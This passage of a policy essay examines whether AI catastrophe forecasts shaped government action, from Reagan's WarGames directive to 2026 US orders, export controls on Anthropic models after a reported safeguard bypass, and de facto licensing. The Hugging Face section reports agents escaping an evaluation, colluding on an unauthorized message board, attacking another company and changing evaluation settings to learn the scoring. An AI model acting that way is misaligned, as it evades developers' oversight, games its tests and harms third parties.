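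For now, the *Qiushi* essay is best described as a public position that the party has allowed into print without committing the government to it. The essay does not require companies to test anything or give regulators the power to stop a training run, and the journal publishes many essays that no law follows. A change of policy would take a law, a regulation or a decision by the leadership.

### Concern or diplomacy?

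There are reasons to think China's concern is real. The warnings appeared in *Qiushi*, which is written for party officials, and a government that only wanted to impress foreigners could have kept them for the UN. The Communist Party also has its own reason to fear loss of control, because it tolerates no rival center of power and a superintelligence that obeyed nobody would be one. The 2025 request for emergency systems concerned China's own preparations, which a diplomatic campaign would not have required.

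But China has much to gain from sounding worried. While the United States rejects global governance, China can endorse it at the UN without expecting to have to comply, and can appeal to countries that fear being left behind by both powers. The warnings are also mainly about American models. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reported the UN panel's findings at length and identified OpenAI and Hugging Face as American. If frontier AI development slowed, Chinese companies would have time to catch up. That September, the minister of state security described AI as a battleground, which is hard to reconcile with a leadership that puts common survival first.

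Both readings can be true. Governments have often feared a weapon while trying to use talks about it to their own advantage, and they still reached agreements on nuclear arms. China's speeches can't show how much of its concern is real, but its treatment of its own companies could. If the promised standards require developers to test for loss of control and let regulators halt a dangerous training run, China will have accepted restrictions that diplomacy alone does not require. China has not offered to slow development in any of its statements so far. Vance's objection that it might not join a pause therefore still stands, although the *Qiushi* essay makes it harder to claim that Beijing would see no reason to discuss one.

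## When does attention turn into policy?

Two older theories of politics help explain why governments act on some warnings and only talk about others. The political scientist John Kingdon proposed one in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. In his view, policy changes when officials recognize a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the political moment is favorable. These conditions usually develop separately and coincide only for short periods, which Kingdon called policy windows. People who use a window have often promoted the same proposal for years while waiting for a problem that fits it.

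Kingdon's theory explains several failures since 2023. Schumer's Senate forums addressed a recognized problem in a cooperative mood, but had no draft law. California's SB 1047 was a detailed proposal for a recognized problem, but the governor opposed it. Sanders and Casar already had a bill when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but no majority.

In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that only specialists care about a problem until some event alarms the public. In his account, people at first feel confident that the government can solve the problem. Then they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay, they lose interest, and another problem takes its place. Downs added that agencies and programs founded at the height of the alarm usually survive the public's loss of interest.

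The years from 2023 to 2025 fit this pattern well, since attention to catastrophe faded at the summits while the British testing institute carried on. The revival in 2026 fits less well. Downs allowed that a faded problem could occasionally regain attention, but he was writing about conditions such as pollution and poverty, which most people could get used to. AI models keep gaining new abilities, and each one can start the cycle again.

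### A test for influence

Neither theory can settle whether a particular forecast caused a particular act. To judge this, it helps to ask whether the forecast reached the decision-makers before they acted, whether their official papers or the participants mention it, and whether something else would explain the act equally well.

The test has known errors. Officials may leave out a forecast because citing it would embarrass them, especially under a president who calls such forecasts a hoax. Politicians also cite warnings to support plans they already had, as von der Leyen did when she used the extinction statement to promote the AI Act. If an act fails the test, the forecast's influence is unproven, but it may still have had some.

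### Reagan and *WarGames*

An older case nearly qualifies as attention turning into policy. In the film *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, because the machine does not distinguish its simulation from reality. President Ronald Reagan watched the film within days of its release. According to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan*, he put down his index cards at a White House meeting with cabinet members and members of Congress on 8 June, asked whether anyone had seen the film, and retold the plot at length.

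In *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Memos, studies and working groups followed, and on 17 September 1984, fifteen months after asking the question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers.

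The film came out before the directive, and Kaplan's account connects the two through President Reagan's own question. A rival explanation is a series of break-ins by a group of young hackers from Milwaukee, who got into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and a New York cancer hospital. The FBI caught them in the summer of 1983, and Congress held hearings that autumn. The break-ins might have led to a directive anyway, but Reagan had asked his question before they made the news.

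Vessey could answer within a week because specialists already knew about the problem. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned about it in 1967 and had also advised the film's screenwriters. His warning reached the president sixteen years later, through the film. The government probably acted when it did because of the film, but people like Ware determined what action it took.

*WarGames* is as much about a machine that nobody should have trusted with nuclear weapons as it is about a hacker. The directive covered only the hacking, for which Reagan's officials had specialists and a responsible agency. It did not address how much control a computer should have over a decision to launch missiles.

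Part of the resulting policy outlasted Reagan's presidency. His directive gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, a leading role in securing government computers. Congress thought this gave a spy agency too much power, and in 1987 it made the federal standards bureau responsible for securing most civilian systems. In 1990 a new directive replaced Reagan's. According to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), the new directive established the Committee on National Security Systems, and 36 years later Trump's order on frontier models gave that committee its first task.

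### The June order and what prompted it

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Much of the order concerns ordinary cyber defense. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their own systems, and the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse through which companies and the government coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

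The order directed agencies to develop a classified test of frontier models' hacking ability, which the NSA's director uses to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can select those partners with officials. The order expressly bars using this section to create a mandatory license.

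Hacking is the only ability that counts toward the threshold. The order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking, even if it could deceive its testers or help design a biological virus. The text does not mention extinction, loss of control or any forecast.

Officials' comments to reporters point the same way. In May, people in the administration and the industry told the *New York Times* that the White House wanted to avoid the political repercussions of a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Considers Vetting AI Models Before They Are Released* (2026). Two days later Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said models should reach the public only after developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug". He was talking about risks to business and government networks, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to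 Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

*AI 2027*, which features AI systems that hack, appeared fourteen months before the order and could have influenced it. But no official named it, and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April is enough to explain the order, since the administration was responding to an ability the company had demonstrated.

Kingdon's other conditions were also in place. Leading developers already let the government's AI testing center examine their models voluntarily, so officials could extend an existing practice. Anthropic had worked with them on the approach since April. The politics were more difficult, but two camps had reasons to want oversight that didn't depend on believing in an AI takeover. TechCentral.ie describes one camp around Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that feared misuse of the models and wanted to keep them out of Chinese hands, and a middle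 camp around Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that favored voluntary early access.

Trump called off an earlier version of the AI executive order on 21 May after Sacks and others lobbied against it. He said publicly that he feared weakening America's technological lead. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) also reported practical doubts, including why the Treasury was involved and whether companies could still share a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

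The order came back twelve days later. Trump approved it on a Monday night after a White House meeting, and aides drafted the final wording the next morning, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. He signed it without a ceremony. The aides had cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30 and changed little else of substance.

PPC Land compares Trump's order to the safety review in Biden's, which Trump had revoked seventeen months earlier. The two cover similar companies, but Biden's required developers to report their training plans and test results, while Trump's invites them to hand over the model itself. A government learns more from testing a model than from reading its developer's report, but under Trump's order it can do so only if the developer agrees. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied in a social media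 post that it was overseeing models, saying that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, ten days after signing a voluntary order, the administration issued a compulsory directive barring all foreign nationals from using either version of a new Anthropic model. The company had released both versions on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of organizations working on cyber defense.

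Export controls restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, and under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The directive therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not immediately check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone. The AP called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models (*Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline*, 2026).

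The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) wrote that the method reportedly opened access to Mythos 5 and made the White House worry about China. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), however, maintains that the method only got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

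Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can repeat the comparison. If the result is right, the government took its strongest action against an AI company over an ability that models already on the market had. The most likely reason is that officials had spent two months thinking about Mythos, and this influenced how they interpreted the Amazon report.

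Hostility toward Anthropic is another possible explanation. It may have made officials less patient with the company, but it cannot explain why OpenAI was also holding back a model at the government's request on 26 June. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court for months over an attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, while OpenAI had no such dispute. Yet the government approved access for some American organizations that same day and lifted the controls on 30 June, once Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the method more than 99% of the time.

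The episode pleased few observers. In *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Chatham House called the policy volatile and thought it undercut safety efforts elsewhere. Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and fair procedure. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter had not specified the security concern.

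### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now licenses frontier models without admitting it. Conner (2026) made the case that October in a Lawfare piece, *The Many Open Questions*, and the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives his reasoning at length.

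He concedes that no single step created a license. The June order invited companies to cooperate, and the export controls then showed them what the government could do to a company's product. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Sam Altman told customers it was "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a full release. A company that asks for permission and waits to receive it is in much the same position as one applying for a license.

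The main legal objection is that Congress never authorized a mandatory permit. Just Security pointed out that the order cites no law allowing one, and expected courts to stop any attempt to impose it. That is probably right, but the administration did not need a formal permit requirement, because export controls already have a basis in law and a directive against foreign users had the same effect as a ban on release. A company could challenge such a directive in court, but it would lose sales in the meantime.

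Conner's evidence is still limited to two companies over a few weeks, and both models reached the public. Nobody has yet tested the system by refusing a request, so it is hard to say how much of OpenAI's cooperation came from fear and how much from ordinary caution about a model with strong hacking abilities.

Conner's worry about secrecy is easier to support. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it lets companies share them with allied governments. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, is suing for the information, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). Under a licensing system with published criteria, a company that is denied a license can at least see why and appeal. Conner writes that under secret rules, a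 president could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in. He does not show that either has happened.

None of this has much to do with the forecasts. Officials gained a good deal of power over when companies release their models, which many people who fear an AI takeover have asked for, but the officials acquired it to deal with hackers and China. They could use the same power against a model that seemed likely to escape control, but the test that determines which models are covered doesn't measure that risk.

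### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face, which was close to what the forecasters had described. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation more than to steal the answers. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), on 19 July five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers and changed evaluation settings.

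Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. Their goal was fairly harmless, but they pursued it against their developer's wishes and coordinated without permission. That makes the incident a better test of the warnings than a customer misusing a model. OpenAI called it a "warning shot".

The federal government has imposed no binding measure in response to the attack. Members of Congress cited it when they asked for votes on their bills, the UN's scientific panel studied it, and companies signed Trump's voluntary accord in September. In June, by contrast, two commercial models went offline worldwide within days of their release because of a method that may have added nothing to what hackers could already do.

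Kingdon's conditions, not the size of the danger, explain that difference. The Commerce Department had a tool it could use the same afternoon to restrict foreign access, and few politicians object to keeping technology from China. It had no comparable tool for agents that escape from their own developer's tests. The models were not on sale, and there was no foreign enemy to blame.

California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state didn't need a new law, but it did need a court willing to apply an existing one. The attack is enough to explain the suit, because no state could have sued over an attack before it happened.

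The forecasts may matter more at trial. Whether a company should have foreseen a harm often depends on what people in its field knew at the time, and researchers had for years published warnings about agents that deceive their operators or escape from tests. A lawyer for California could use those warnings as evidence without persuading the judge that AI might cause human extinction. OpenAI could reply that general warnings don't let a company predict which safeguard will fail. A ruling against OpenAI would give other developers a financial reason to take such warnings seriously, but the case has barely begun.

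### A request to pause

In early December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, and to leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg summarized the report in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses their AI systems had found. They say these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

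When Anthropic and OpenAI published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) on 5 December, they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

If the report is accurate, part of an administration that rejects slowing AI asked for a complete stop in one field. It didn't need to accept any forecast to do this, because the companies had found actual weaknesses and the NSA's own work depends on codes. The request also concerned research inside the companies, the stage at which forecasters expect loss of control to begin. The June order barely touches that research.

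The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues against slowing down. She favors careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Vance made the same kind of objection to a general pause. The objection is stronger here because researchers who stop looking for weaknesses also delay repairs, while an attacker elsewhere might keep looking.

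### The cases side by side

| Warning or event | Leader's position | Measure | Binding? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames*, 1983 | Reagan asked whether it could happen | Directive on government computers, 1984 | Yes, on agencies | Partly; Congress narrowed it in 1987 and a new directive replaced it in 1990 |
| Extinction statement and fears of fraud and fakes, 2023 | Biden was worried, mostly about present harms | Duty to report on large models | Yes | No, Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
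| Extinction statement, 2023 | Sunak took the risk seriously but urged calm | British AI Safety Institute | No | Yes, under another name |
| Warnings about catastrophe and the veto of SB 1047 | Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a disaster | California's SB 53, 2025 | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Trump wanted security without burdens on industry | Order on early access to models | No | In force, with its details secret |
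| Amazon's report on Fable 5, June 2026 | The administration cited national security | Export controls on Anthropic's models | Yes | 18 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Trump later called fears of rogue AI a hoax | California's lawsuit | Not unless a court rules for the state | Pending |
| Insiders' warnings, September 2026 | Trump called the danger a hoax | Accord on audits | No | In place since September |
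| Weaknesses in cryptography, late 2026 | The NSA reportedly wanted a pause | Request to two companies | No | The companies announced no pause |

A leader's stated position on AI risk is a poor guide to what their government will do. Sunak talked about extinction but created an institute that could not compel anyone, while the administration of a president who later called the danger a hoax forced a company to withdraw its best models. The binding measures did not last longer than the voluntary ones. The export controls ended as soon as officials were satisfied, as such controls should, but Biden's reporting duty ended because a president could revoke it with one signature. By contrast, California's legislature would have to vote to repeal SB 53.

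### Preparation, events or backlash

One explanation for this record is that forecasts prepare officials to understand later events. Vance is the obvious example because he had read *AI 2027*, but he has never connected it with his alarm about Mythos. The government's AI testing center is better evidence. It dates from the time of the Bletchley summit, when leaders were discussing the extinction warnings. In June 2026 its researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. Without such a center, the White House would have had to rely more on Anthropic's own claims.

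The warnings also helped cause some of the events. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they worried about safety, and a company with those worries is more likely to test a model for dangerous abilities, tell the government what it finds and hold the model back. A less worried company might have released a model like Mythos without briefing the government, and officials would then have learned about its abilities from the first attacks.

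Most of the federal government was nevertheless unprepared. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks and so had done "no preparatory work" and hired no experts. PYMNTS quotes him calling the result an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. Khan had a partisan reason to be critical, but two models were withdrawn over a disputed report and returned within three weeks, which fits his description. If the administration had used three years of forecasts to prepare, it would probably have already agreed on how to judge such a report.

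Events alone explain the White House's response well. Had nobody written *AI 2027*, Anthropic would presumably still have announced Mythos, Vance would still have called the company heads, and the order would probably read much as it does now. But events alone are a poor explanation for the laws in California and Europe, where legislators named loss of control among the dangers well before any agent had broken into another company. They also don't explain why the attack on Hugging Face led to a much smaller response than the jailbreak, even though it was far more alarming. Events lead to policy only when somebody can explain what they mean and has a measure to propose, and for loss of control the people with proposals were mostly in Congress or outside the government.

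The last possibility is that warnings can speed up the race they are meant to prevent, because a technology that could overpower humanity also sounds like one a government should own. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding. Something similar happened with Mythos, when some officials wanted protection from such models while others studied whether their hacking abilities could be useful to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The June order accordingly aims both to promote advanced AI and to guard against it.

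They can also turn a technical question into a partisan one. In May the objection to "doomers" helped stop Trump's order, and in September the insiders' warnings prompted his "hoax" posts. The measurable harm has been modest so far. When the order came back, it gave the government 60 fewer days of access. Three days after the first posts, Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails, so they had kept working on the problem at least until then. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that when Trump signed the accord on 29 September, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them.

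The backlash may have done more damage in ways that are harder to measure. A Republican who might have supported a bill on loss of control now has to contradict the president to do it, and the officials who keep working on AI have good reason to describe every danger as hacking. These pressures would produce the record of 2026 even if some of them privately feared more than hacking. They would also leave officials with rules designed for hackers when they face a model that causes trouble on its own.

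Events seem to have determined when the federal government acted and what it acted on. Forecasts had more influence earlier and further from the White House, on the people who founded testing bodies, wrote definitions into state and European law, and decided what to look for in a new model. Campaigners who want a forecast to change policy would therefore do well to have a draft law and trained staff ready before the next incident, because improvising officials will use whatever power they already have.

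They may also have to start again with new officials. Wiles had coordinated AI policy across the government for about eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, but she is no longer chief of staff. The clearinghouse and the NSA's classified test belong to agencies and could continue after the people who set them up leave, as the committee on national security systems did. But Congress has not written either into law, and the next president could revoke the June order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.
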